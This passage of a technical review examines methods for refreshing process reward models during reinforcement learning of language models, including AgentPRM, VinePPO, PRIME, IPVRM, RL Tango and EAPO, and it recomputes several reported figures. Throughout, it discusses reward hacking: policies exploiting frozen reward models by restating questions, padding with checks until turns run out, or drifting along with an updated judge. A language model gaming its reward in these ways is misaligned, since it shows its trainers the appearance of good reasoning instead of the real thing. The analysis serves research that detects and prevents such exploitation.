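A more direct test of staleness would pair the round-4 policy with the round-2 PPM. Guan and colleagues report results for the new PPMs with an old policy, but not for the reverse.

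### Three rounds with an agent

In *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-level Process Refinement*, Xiong, Song and colleagues trained agents iteratively, using Monte Carlo estimates of step rewards. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* also works in rounds, but trains a PRM on the estimates and then uses that PRM as the reward for RL. (Its method is called AgentPRM, like the separate paper on promise and progress.) The tasks come from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores by typing commands such as "go to shelf 1", with at most 30 actions per task.

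In each of three rounds, the current policy made 10,000 attempts at tasks, a PRM learned from the results, and the policy then trained against that PRM. Both models were versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The label for an action in a given situation was the average result of all attempts that took that action there, with later rewards discounted. Repeated attempts at a household task often reach the same situation, so this method doesn't require extra completions. It would work less well for mathematics, where two solutions seldom have the same text for more than a few steps.

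In each round, the KL penalty kept the policy close to the previous round's policy rather than the original one. The PRM had been trained on attempts by the previous round's policy.

The table gives success rates on 134 unfamiliar tasks. In the best-of-16 runs, the PRM chose among 16 candidate actions at every turn.

| Policy | Alone | Best-of-16 | Source of the PRM's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 64.9% | 67.9% | Starting policy |
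| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% | Starting policy |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% | Round-1 policy |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% | Round-2 policy |

The best evidence for fresh labels is that the policy's success leveled off by the end of the first round, then improved considerably within 150 steps of training against a new PRM. The author attributes the leveling off to over-optimization, in which the policy exploits the PRM outside its training distribution.

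Two other changes could have produced some of the gain. The new round also moved the reference point of the KL penalty, which gave the policy room to change further. The new PRM also learned from more successful attempts, which the author suggests made it a better guide. A control run that moved the reference point but kept the old PRM could have separated these explanations.

The old PRM also helped the round-1 policy, although its labels came from the starting policy. In best-of-16, it raised success from 73.9% to 84.3%, two tasks short of the 85.8% that the round-2 policy reached without a PRM. The old labels therefore still contained information that the first round of RL hadn't used, and some of the second round's gain might have been possible without new labels. The third round gained three tasks, which is within the range of chance.

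To isolate the effect of fresh solutions, one could start two RL runs from the same partly trained policy, one with a new PRM trained on the old policy's solutions and the other with a new PRM trained on the current policy's, keeping everything else the same. A third run could use a PRM trained on the current policy's solutions with the current policy also serving as the completer, to test whether updating the success rates helps.

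### New rollouts at every update

A PRM can be retrained after every hundred updates, but the limiting case is to make new estimates at every update and keep no reward model. VinePPO (2024) does this by modifying proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm. PPO usually trains a second network, the value network, to predict the policy's success from each prefix. This network is updated together with the policy, but its predictions can still be wrong or lag behind the policy.

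VinePPO replaces the value network with rollouts. The current policy writes a solution and then completes each of its prefixes several times, and the success rates are used to estimate each step's advantage. The policy trains on these estimates, which are discarded after the update. They are noisy, but they can't become stale, and they all come from checked answers.

The VinePPO paper also found that PPO's value networks barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps from the same prefix. A PRM could have the same weakness, in which case keeping it up to date would not make its step rewards useful.

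Running new rollouts at every update requires a great deal of sampling. In an invented example, each update uses 512 solutions of ten steps with eight rollouts per step, or about 41,000 completions. Over 400 updates, that is 16.4 million completions, compared with 1.28 million for four refreshes of the size described above. VinePPO's updates take longer than PPO's, but in its developers' experiments on mathematics it needed fewer of them and reached PPO's best accuracy in less time overall.

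Outcome-only training is a harder comparison, since it has no value network to get wrong. Suppose again that a step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. Outcome-only credit for this step has a standard deviation of 0.49. The difference between two values estimated from eight rollouts each has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{8}} \approx 0.25$$

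This is half as much noise, which outcome-only training could also achieve by averaging over about four times as many solutions. For a ten-step solution, the rollouts contain as much text as 44 further solutions, so sampling more solutions reduces noise with less text. The comparison is different for time, because the policy has to train on the extra solutions but not on the rollouts.

Singh and colleagues found in their runs that even fresh advantages can do harm when added to the outcome reward with a large weight. VinePPO uses the advantages in place of the usual credit, so it has no such weight to set.

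VinePPO also does not produce a model that can score solutions after training, so using a PRM for best-of-N selection on problems with unknown answers still requires training one.

### Why old rollouts can't simply be reweighted

It would save a lot of compute to reuse the old rollouts. In principle, importance sampling makes this possible. It multiplies each old result by how much more or less likely the new policy is to write the same rollout:

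$$V^{\text{new}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid c)}\,R(y)\right]$$

Here $y$ is a rollout from prefix $c$, and $R(y)$ is 1 if its answer is right. The formula is exact on average, as long as the old policy could have generated any rollout the new one can. Computing the ratio takes one pass of the new policy over existing text, which is much faster than generating new rollouts.

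The trouble is that the ratio for a rollout is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new policy makes each token just 2% more likely, the ratio over 300 tokens is

$$1.02^{300} \approx 380$$

If each token is 2% less likely, the ratio is 0.002. Suppose one of eight rollouts has a ratio of about 380 and the other seven have ratios of 0.002. If the first rollout is right, the estimated success rate is about 380/8, or 48, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Dividing by the sum of the ratios instead of by eight keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on one rollout.

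Ratios this extreme are not unusual. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred old 300-token rollouts are about as informative as five new ones. The ratios stay manageable only for short rollouts. In the first case, for instance, the ratio is 1.8 over 30 tokens. But short rollouts start near the end of a solution, where the outcome is often already decided and old labels are least likely to be wrong.

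PPO clips large ratios to keep updates small, but reweighting with clipped ratios gives a biased estimate of the new policy's success rate. Reweighting also can't label prefixes that the old policy never generated.

No PRM study seems to have tried refreshing step labels this way. The ratios might still help choose which prefixes to relabel, because a prefix whose old rollouts all have ratios near 1 probably needs new rollouts less urgently.

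### Widening the training data in advance

A PRM would need fewer refreshes if its first training set already contained the kinds of steps that the policy will generate later. Collecting solutions from several generators is one way to attempt this, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, a PRM trained on solutions from both the target policy and another policy did somewhat better than one trained only on the other policy's solutions, but hardly better than one trained only on the target policy's. A mixture seems a reasonable precaution when the future policy is unknown, but it adds little if the data already includes solutions from the right generator.

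Later checkpoints from an earlier RL run might resemble the future policy more closely than unrelated models do. But in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiment, a new agent still exploited a frozen reward model that had been trained on clips from throughout another agent's training.

#### A model that learns to write errors

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to produce mistakes that the PRM misses, rather than relying on other models to happen to make them. The generator and the PRM both started from Llama-3.1-8B, and the training problems came from MATH, which includes worked solutions.

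The generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to turn it into a wrong one. The PRM then classifies the result as correct or incorrect. A program decides who is right by comparing the new step with the reference solution, using measures such as text similarity, matching names and numbers, and the order of operations. The rewards are:

| The generator's step | The PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
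|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator is penalized only for failing to write an error, so it can't win by producing correct steps that confuse the PRM. Each model trains for five updates while the other stays fixed, and then they switch. Half of the PRM's data consists of correct reference steps, and the other half comes from current and past versions of the generator. The past versions are meant to stop the PRM from forgetting older kinds of error. These labels don't depend on a completer, so they don't become wrong when a policy improves. But the program may mark a correct step as wrong if it takes a different approach from the reference.

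The errors became subtler as training progressed. On one problem about dice, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rules, and by the end it gave equal weight to probabilities that should have had different weights.

Juneja and colleagues used the finished PRM to guide four solvers with 12B to 120B parameters on five benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier PRM, whose labels came from tree search, and a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance-exam problems unlike the training data. The gains calculated from the paper's individual scores are smaller, averaging about 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. The gain on OlympiadBench is about 5.2 points, but the new PRM is slightly worse than the earlier one on MATH-500, which resembles the training data.

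This discrepancy also affects the claim that ordinary PRMs become less useful as solvers get stronger. Juneja and colleagues report that the tree-search PRM beats a prompting method by 1.6 points with a 12B solver but loses to it by 7.6 with a 27B one. The drop seems to come from a reported average of 72.6 for the larger solver, whose five scores average 79.9. Computed from the individual scores, the PRM's advantage is 1.3 points with the smaller solver and 2.2 with the larger, so there is no sign of a decline.

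The RL results bear more directly on staleness. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH with GRPO and compared three rewards.

| Reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Final answer only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| Tree-search PRM | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

The adversarially trained PRM gave the best result on each benchmark, including MATH-500, where it had no advantage in search. It may have been harder to exploit, or it may have given better rewards from the first update. Final accuracies alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the curves of process scores and accuracy during training would help.

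#### Do these errors resemble a trained policy's?

The error-writing generator resembles a policy in RL in one respect, which is that both learn from the PRM's scores and so tend to produce wrong steps that the PRM scores too highly. A fixed collection of ordinary mistakes isn't adapted to the PRM in this way.

However, the generator is only allowed to replace a correct step with a wrong one. A policy can raise its score in other ways, and several of the failures under frozen PRMs involved no false statements. Setlur and colleagues' policy restated the question, and the trailer-editing agent checked its work until it ran out of turns. A restatement is a correct step, so the game penalizes the generator for writing it and never trains the PRM to score it lower. The generator also always starts from a human-written reference solution, while a policy late in training continues from many steps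 of its own, which may be in a very different style.

The coverage of genuine errors also has gaps. The PRM accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where the function wasn't concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator has trouble writing errors that violate a theorem's conditions, possibly because the model is too small. In a separate test, a larger generator improved results more than a larger PRM did.

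One could measure how closely the invented errors resemble real ones by training a policy against an ordinary frozen PRM until the policy's accuracy starts to fall, then collecting the wrong solutions that this PRM scores highly. If the adversarially trained PRM gives most of them low scores, training on invented errors has taught it to detect real ones. If it doesn't, those solutions are the ones to label in the next refresh.

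## Updating the reward model during training from checked answers

Rollout labels require extra completions, but RL with an outcome reward already checks the final answer of every solution the policy writes. A reward model that learned to score steps from those checks alone would not need the extra completions and could train on the current policy's solutions at every update.

PRIME, the best-known method of this kind, uses an implicit PRM. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed PRIME in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* because they expect any policy to exploit a fixed reward model eventually, and they consider step labels too costly to collect again during RL.

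### Step scores without step labels

An implicit PRM is an ordinary language model, $\pi_\phi$, whose scores come from a comparison with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for a token $y_t$ is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the problem and everything written so far, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The reward is positive if the reward model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does. Adding up the token rewards gives a score for a step or for a whole solution.

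Training uses only the score of the whole solution, $r_\phi(y)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns this score into a number between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy loss compares it with the outcome $R$:

$$\ell = -R \log \sigma(r_\phi(y)) - (1-R)\log\left(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\right)$$

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) showed that a model trained this way also scores prefixes. Let $v_\phi(c_t)$ be the sum of the token rewards up to the end of prefix $c_t$. Then

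$$v_\phi(c_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c_t)}\left[\exp\left(r_\phi(y)/\beta\right)\right]$$

This holds because $\exp(r_\phi(y)/\beta)$ is the reward model's probability for the whole solution divided by the reference model's. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's continuations of the prefix $c_t$ replaces the reference model's continuation probabilities with the reward model's, which sum to 1. Only the ratio for the prefix remains, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $v_\phi(c_t)$.

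A prefix score is therefore an average of whole-solution scores over the reference model's continuations, weighted towards the highest-scoring ones. The reference model plays the completer's role, although nobody samples continuations from it. The equation holds for any reward model parameters, so it guarantees only that the prefix scores are consistent with the reward model's scores for finished solutions, which may still be wrong.

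With perfect training, the step rewards have a simple form. Suppose the reference model also writes the training solutions. The loss is then lowest when the reward model matches the reference model with all wrong solutions removed, and the reward for a step is

$$\beta \log \frac{V^{\text{ref}}(c_t)}{V^{\text{ref}}(c_{t-1})}$$

A step that raises the reference model's success rate from 0.02 to 0.04 earns the same reward as one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, although their advantages are 0.02 and 0.4. With either measure, the reward depends on which model's success rate is used. Cui and colleagues tried both the starting model and the current policy as the reference, and training went about equally well.

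### One training step of PRIME

At the start, the policy, the reward model and the reference model are all copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token reward is zero. Each training step then runs like this:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem in a batch (four in the main runs).
2. A program checks the final answers.
3. A filter drops problems that are too easy or too hard. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the remaining ones as those with both right and wrong solutions.
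4. The reward model and the reference model each process the solutions once, which gives the token rewards.
5. The reward model takes an update on the cross-entropy loss, with the checked answers as labels.
6. The program combines the token rewards and outcomes into an advantage for each token.
7. The policy takes an update with PPO's clipped loss.

The token rewards in step 6 come from the reward model before its update. Cui and colleagues also tried recomputing them after the update. This made the reward model more accurate on the batch but barely changed the policy's training rewards, so they left the recomputation out.

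The advantage has a process part and an outcome part, each with its own baseline from the other $K-1$ solutions to the same problem:

$$A^i_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T_i}\left[r_\phi(y^i_s) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\bar r_\phi(y^j)\right] + \left[R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\right]$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of solution $i$ in tokens, and $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is the average reward per token of solution $j$. A token gets credit for its own reward and the rewards of all later tokens.

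As an invented example, take the problem 7 × 8 − 6, with two solutions and $\beta = 1$. For simplicity, "− 6" counts as a single token.

| Solution | Token | Reference probability | Reward model probability | Token reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 | +1.94 |
| | − 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | +1.65 |
| | = | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | +1.45 |
| | 50 | 0.90 | 0.945 | +0.05 | +1.25 |
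| Wrong | 54 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 | −1.94 |
| | − 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −1.21 |
| | = | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −1.18 |
| | 48 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.11 | −1.14 |

The outcome part adds +1 to every token of the right solution and −1 to every token of the wrong one. The process part adds a much larger penalty to the mistake (−0.94) than to the harmless tokens after it (about −0.2 each).

The baseline can also make credit depend on solution length. In the example, the wrong solution averages −0.20 per token, so subtracting this baseline adds 0.20 to the right solution's credit for each token still to come, including tokens whose own reward is zero. Even a small baseline can have a noticeable effect in solutions with hundreds of tokens.

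The survey also describes PURE, another RL method, motivated by the objection that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets the policy exploit steps whose rewards are too high. This objection applies only partly to PRIME. Apart from the baseline, PRIME's token rewards from $t$ onwards add up to $r_\phi(y)$ minus the score of the prefix before $t$, so errors in the scores between those two cancel.

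Cui and colleagues describe their process rewards as potential-based shaping, which normally leaves the optimal policy unchanged. However, their reward still includes the learned score of the finished solution, $r_\phi(y)$, so this guarantee holds only to the extent that the score agrees with the checked answer. Every update to the reward model trains the score to match the checked answers on the current policy's solutions, while a frozen reward model gets no such correction.

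### A frozen PRM compared with an updated one

Cui and colleagues tested the effect of updating the reward model by comparing three RL runs. For the first two, they trained an implicit PRM, EurusPRM, from the same fine-tuned 7B model that the policy started from, using 500,000 additional examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. They froze EurusPRM in one run and updated it at every step in the other. The third run used the fine-tuned model itself as the initial reward model, with updates. During training, they paired right solutions with wrong ones and measured how often the reward model ranked the right one higher.

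Cui and colleagues report the results as curves over roughly 200 steps, without exact values. The frozen model's accuracy started high and gradually declined, while the accuracy of both updated models rose. The policy did better with the updated EurusPRM than with the frozen one. The run without EurusPRM did best by a clear margin, even though its reward model started with no training as a PRM. They suspect that starting the policy and the reward model from the same weights reduces the mismatch between them.

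This result is the most direct evidence of staleness in a language-model PRM, but it shows only one kind of staleness. The test compares finished solutions, which are right or wrong whichever policy wrote them, so outdated success rates can't explain the frozen model's decline. The policy's solutions must have become harder for that model to rank, either because they grew less like its training data or because RL favored solutions the model overrated. The policy's mistakes may also have become subtler as it improved, but the updated models became more accurate even though their policies were improving too.

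This comparison is limited because each model ranked solutions from its own run, so both the models and the solutions differed. Ranking whole solutions also doesn't show whether the scores for individual steps got worse.

#### Gains and overhead

The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks after 240 training steps.

| RL algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
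|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

(RLOO is the leave-one-out method in the formula above, and REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method. The paper gives 36.9 for outcome-only RLOO, but its seven individual scores average 38.1.)

A training step took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 without it. That is 28% longer, although the paper's text gives 24%. Updating the reward model accounted for nearly all of the difference. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome-only RLOO in 40% as many steps, so it took about half as long overall. For a model that writes long reasoning traces, the overhead fell to about 18%, because generating solutions takes up a larger share of each step.

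Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME with VinePPO, which makes new rollouts at every update. They trained a 1.1B model with each method for 96 steps on the same hardware. PRIME finished in 1.2 hours with 18.8% accuracy on MATH-500, and VinePPO finished in 13.9 hours with 18.4%. The accuracies are too close to show which method is more accurate, but PRIME was about 11 times as fast.

The size of the reward model made little difference. With a 7B policy, reward models of 3B, 7B and 14B parameters led to average accuracies of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8.

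### Learning from pairs and from expert solutions

PRIME rewards every token, which may be too fine for an agent that takes many turns. Each turn can contain a long stretch of reasoning before a single action such as a click. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give one reward per turn instead. Their method, OPRL, also learns from rankings rather than from separate right-or-wrong labels. The current policy attempts a task several times, and a program or another model ranks the attempts. The reward model then trains on pairs, with the loss

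$$-\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(\tau^+) - r_\phi(\tau^-)\right)$$

where $\tau^+$ is the better attempt and $\tau^-$ the worse one. The reference model is the policy's previous version, so a turn's reward measures how much more likely the updated reward model makes it than that policy did. The advantage for each turn is the normalized outcome of the attempt plus the normalized reward for that turn.

The theory in the OPRL paper shows that when the reference is the current policy, the process reward on its own pushes the policy's probabilities towards the reward model's, so the reward model acts as a slightly better policy for the agent to imitate. Liu and colleagues also prove that, if the reward model fits perfectly, the rewards in an attempt add up to the attempt's true quality plus a constant for the task. But the policy update credits each turn with only its own reward, not the sum from that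 turn onwards, so the proof doesn't rule out the misleading credit that immediate rewards can cause.

They report better results than other RL methods on an online shopping task and a box-pushing puzzle. In SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment, goal completion rose by up to 14% when the agent talked with a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked with GPT-4o. SOTOPIA's tasks have no checkable answers, so the ranking there depends on a learned judge, which the policy could learn to exploit.

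*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of good behavior, in this case an expert's solutions. In each iteration, the reward model trains on a mix of the policy's solutions and the expert's solutions to the same problems. It learns to score the expert's solutions higher and the policy's wrong solutions lower, and then the policy trains on the new scores. The method needs the expert's solutions, but not step labels or access to the expert model.

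In theory, each of the policy's solutions counts in proportion to

$$w = \frac{\exp(r_\phi(\tau))}{\pi_\theta(\tau)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the policy's probability of writing it. Like the ratios for reweighting old rollouts, such weights can be extremely uneven, and here they favor long solutions. At an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, 100 extra tokens multiply the weight by about $e^{30}$, or ten trillion, unless the reward scores offset the difference. Wu and colleagues normalize the weights within each batch, but one solution can still dominate.

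Wu and colleagues report that rePIRL outperforms earlier PRM methods on mathematics and programming with 3B and 4B models. They also argue that PRIME is a special case of their framework that holds only under strict assumptions. However, rePIRL reintroduces a dependence on another model, the expert. The expert's solutions stay correct as the policy improves, but the reward model may learn to recognize the expert's style instead of the quality of its reasoning. It would then penalize the policy for finding a good method that the expert doesn't use.

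### Training on prefixes instead of whole solutions

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object that implicit PRMs learn from the score of the whole solution, while RL uses the scores of its parts. Many ways of dividing a total among the tokens fit the outcome equally well, because raising any token's reward by a small amount changes the loss by the same multiple of that amount, $\sigma(r_\phi(y)) - R$. In the arithmetic example, training pushes down the rewards for "54", "− 6", "=" and "48" equally hard.

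The reward model can still learn where the mistake is from differences between solutions. Since "− 6" also occurs in right solutions, the updates that raise and lower its reward partly cancel, while "54" occurs mostly in wrong solutions, so its reward tends to fall. But longer solutions rarely share much text, so the result depends heavily on how the reward model generalizes, and it can also learn to reward a formatting habit that happens to accompany right answers.

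Gao and colleagues' Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) keeps the log-ratios but applies the outcome to every prefix. It divides the running total by the number of tokens so far, $\bar v_\phi(t) = v_\phi(c_t)/t$, and averages this loss over all prefixes in a solution of $T$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[-R\log\sigma\left(\bar v_\phi(t)-m\right)-(1-R)\log\left(1-\sigma\left(\bar v_\phi(t)+m\right)\right)\right]$$

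The margin $m$ pushes prefixes of right and wrong solutions further apart. Each solution is, in effect, a single rollout from each of its prefixes, completed by the current policy. The labels require no extra sampling, but a lucky or unlucky outcome affects every prefix in the solution.

Gao and colleagues state that this target depends on the policy that writes the continuations, so they keep updating the reward model during RL. They also weight the data so that right and wrong solutions have equal influence. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, each right solution gets a weight of 0.1 and each wrong one 0.9. As a result, the scores separate good prefixes from bad ones but no longer estimate success rates.

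In the table, the ProcessBench columns give F1 scores for finding errors. The last four columns give average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after RL.

| Base model | ProcessBench, implicit PRM | ProcessBench, IPVRM | Outcome-only GRPO | PRIME | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
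| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

DistRL, Gao and colleagues' RL method, also uses IPVRM to score likely tokens that the policy didn't choose, so each solution provides more training signal without extra sampling.

Error-finding improves greatly for three of the four models, but the gains in best-of-N selection are mostly small. There, the solutions came from the same policy as the training data, and the average gain over the ordinary implicit PRM was 3.0 points for the smallest Qwen model and at most 0.4 for the others. Gao and colleagues attribute this contrast to the unfamiliar format of the ProcessBench solutions. An implicit PRM can rank whole solutions in a familiar format and still fail to find the faulty step in a solution whose format is unfamiliar.

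Their experiments also test PRIME separately, with weaker results than in Cui and colleagues' work. PRIME scored less than a point higher than outcome-only GRPO with the Qwen models and lower than GRPO with both Llama models. The clearest evidence for the new loss comes from Qwen3-0.6B, where GRPO reached 13.3 with an ordinary implicit PRM and 16.3 with IPVRM.

Two variants of IPVRM show that the best way to train a PRM also depends on how it will be used. With Qwen3-0.6B, giving earlier prefixes more weight raised the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2 to 43.1. Giving later prefixes more weight lowered the ProcessBench score to 37.2 and raised best-of-N accuracy to 46.5.

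### Verifiers that write out their judgments

A language model can also judge each step in words, rather than through scores computed from probabilities. *RL Tango* (2025) trains such a verifier together with the policy, which it calls the generator. Training alternates between the two, with a fixed number of updates for each. The verifier reads a solution, marks each of its $K$ steps correct or incorrect, and then judges the whole solution. The policy receives $+1/K$ for each step marked correct and $-1/K$ for each step marked incorrect. Its advantage is a weighted mix of these step rewards and the result of checking the answer.

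The verifier is also trained by RL and gets a reward when its final verdict matches the checked answer. It gets a smaller reward for following the required format, which keeps it writing judgments of the steps. The steps have no labels, so the verifier has to learn to judge them as part of reaching the right verdict.

Without a correction, this training soon collapsed because most of the policy's early solutions were wrong and the verifier learned to reject everything. If 90% of solutions are wrong, a verifier that labels every solution incorrect is right 90% of the time but gives the policy no useful step rewards. Tango therefore weights each solution by one over the square root of the number of solutions in its class, correct or incorrect. In this example, each correct solution then counts three times as much as an incorrect one, which raises the correct solutions' share of the total weight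 from 10% to 25%.

*RL Tango* reports an average relative improvement of 25.5% over outcome-only training on five competition-level mathematics benchmarks, and twice the accuracy of GRPO on AIME 2025. Its 7B verifier was also better at finding errors than a 72B Qwen math model on the hardest parts of ProcessBench. But the method both adds a verifier and updates it during training, so the gain over outcome-only training doesn't show the effect of updating alone.

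The paper argues that sampled written judgments are harder to exploit than PRIME's fixed scores because they vary from one sample to the next. That seems only partly right. If the verifier accepts a certain bad step 80% of the time, the policy still earns a positive average reward for writing it, and RL optimizes that average over many updates.

#### A judge that learns from its successes

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, compared an updated judge with a fixed one. Their tasks are questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens. The policy must quote evidence before it reasons and answers. A judge model compares the evidence from all attempts at a question and rates each attempt's evidence from 1 to 5. The total reward weights the answer at 0.6, the evidence at 0.3 and the format at 0.1.

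Every 20 training steps, EAPO fine-tunes the judge on its own recent ratings, using only high ratings for attempts that led to a right answer and low ratings for attempts that led to a wrong one. This added little compute. For a 30B policy, fine-tuning the judge took about 2 GPU hours, compared with about 72 for RL.

The policy's accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, leveled off after step 50 with a fixed judge but kept rising with the updated one. The full method averaged 63.1% over eight benchmarks, compared with 59.2% for outcome-only GRPO and 58.0% before RL. Raising the weight on evidence from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the average to 59.2%, the same as outcome-only GRPO.

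It is less clear whether the fixed judge went out of date. Guan and colleagues tested the judge during fine-tuning by having it choose the best of six pieces of evidence from a sample prepared before training, and its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.0% over 60 steps. The test evidence didn't come from the changing policy, so the result shows that fine-tuning improved the judge in general. A better judge would help the policy even if the fixed one had not become worse.

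The consistency filter also limits what the judge can learn. It removes cases in which good evidence led to a wrong answer through bad reasoning, which would otherwise be mislabeled, but it removes the judge's actual mistakes too, such as a high rating for irrelevant evidence that led to a wrong answer. Fine-tuning can therefore make the judge more consistent on cases it already rates well, but if the judge keeps making the same kind of mistake, few of the remaining examples would correct it.

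### Does updating solve the problem?

#### Fresh scores may add little to outcomes

The better a PRM fits the current policy, the closer it comes to an ordinary value estimate. The policy's own exact advantages add no new direction to its expected update, so even a perfectly updated PRM could at most make the step less noisy or larger. Much the same is true of implicit rewards. If the current policy is the reference and the fit is perfect, summing the step rewards to the end of the solution gives only a stronger outcome signal and a baseline.

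Cui and colleagues reply mainly with an experiment that used the same implicit PRM either as a value estimate or as a reward. They trained with REINFORCE for 240 steps.

| Use of the extra model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| Separate value network as the baseline | 35.8 |
| Implicit PRM as the baseline | 36.6 |
| Implicit PRM as a reward | 37.8 |

They conclude that PRMs work better as rewards than as value models, but their formulas support a narrower conclusion. Token $t$ gets the credit $R - v_\phi(y_{<t})$ when the PRM is used as a baseline, and $R + r_\phi(y) - v_\phi(y_{<t})$ when it is used as a reward. The difference, $r_\phi(y)$, is the same for every token in the solution, so the further gain of 1.2 points can't come from distinguishing good steps from bad ones. It may come from a stronger outcome signal, or from preferring some correct solutions to others.

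The theoretical limit also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. A real PRM applies what it learns from one problem to others, so it can give useful credit on a problem with only four solutions. A prover that differs from the policy would avoid the limit, but its success rates would no longer follow the policy's.

#### Outcomes say little about which step failed

An up-to-date PRM can still identify the wrong step as the mistake. IPVRM narrows the gap between training and use, but it still treats every prefix of a wrong solution as a failure, including prefixes that end before the mistake. Its best ProcessBench score is 45.6, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training used rollout labels checked by a language model, scored 73.5. The base models also differ, so the labels probably don't explain the whole difference in scores.

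One reply is that *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels did not further improve an implicit PRM trained on outcomes. But those labels come from a small completer and are noisy, so better ones might still have helped. A stronger reply is that Tango's verifier also learned only from outcomes but did very well at finding errors, perhaps because a language model that writes out its checks can use knowledge of mathematics it already had.

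#### The two models can drift together

The policy and the reward model learn from the same solutions, so a problem in one can spread to the other. Suppose 60% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones restate the question. The reward model learns to reward restatements, and the policy writes more of them. A frozen reward model would keep rewarding them. An updated one eventually stops, because once nearly all solutions restate the question, restatements no longer help predict the outcome. By then, though, the policy already writes them routinely, and the updates give it no particular incentive to write fewer.

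If the outcome reward has enough weight, checked answers keep the policy from learning to produce wrong answers that the reward model scores highly. They can't stop the reward model from rewarding bad reasoning that happens to reach right answers, or restore variety once the policy has stopped exploring. When Cui and colleagues applied PRIME to base models without fine-tuning them first, progress was fast but leveled off after about 50 steps, even though the reward model was still learning. They suspect that the policy's responses had become too similar.

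As with a refresh, keeping some old solutions in the reward model's training data is a precaution. The labels from checking their answers remain correct, although for IPVRM they still reflect the old policy's success rates.

#### A moving reward is hard to compare

When the reward model changes at every step, a rise in the process reward from 0.1 to 0.3 may mean that the solutions have improved or that the reward model now gives higher scores to solutions of the same quality. Two runs that differ only in their random seed also end up with different reward functions, so their process rewards aren't on the same scale.

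Policies are easy to compare using checked answers and benchmark accuracy, which keep the same meaning throughout training. Cui and colleagues use both. Finding out what the reward model is doing takes more work. Researchers can save its weights at regular intervals and have every saved version score the same set of old and new solutions, which separates changes in how the model scores from changes in the text.

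### Which comparisons are fair

The experiments differ in how well they isolate the effect of updating.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM, frozen and updated | Initial reward model, initial policy, number of steps | Data and compute for the reward model's updates |
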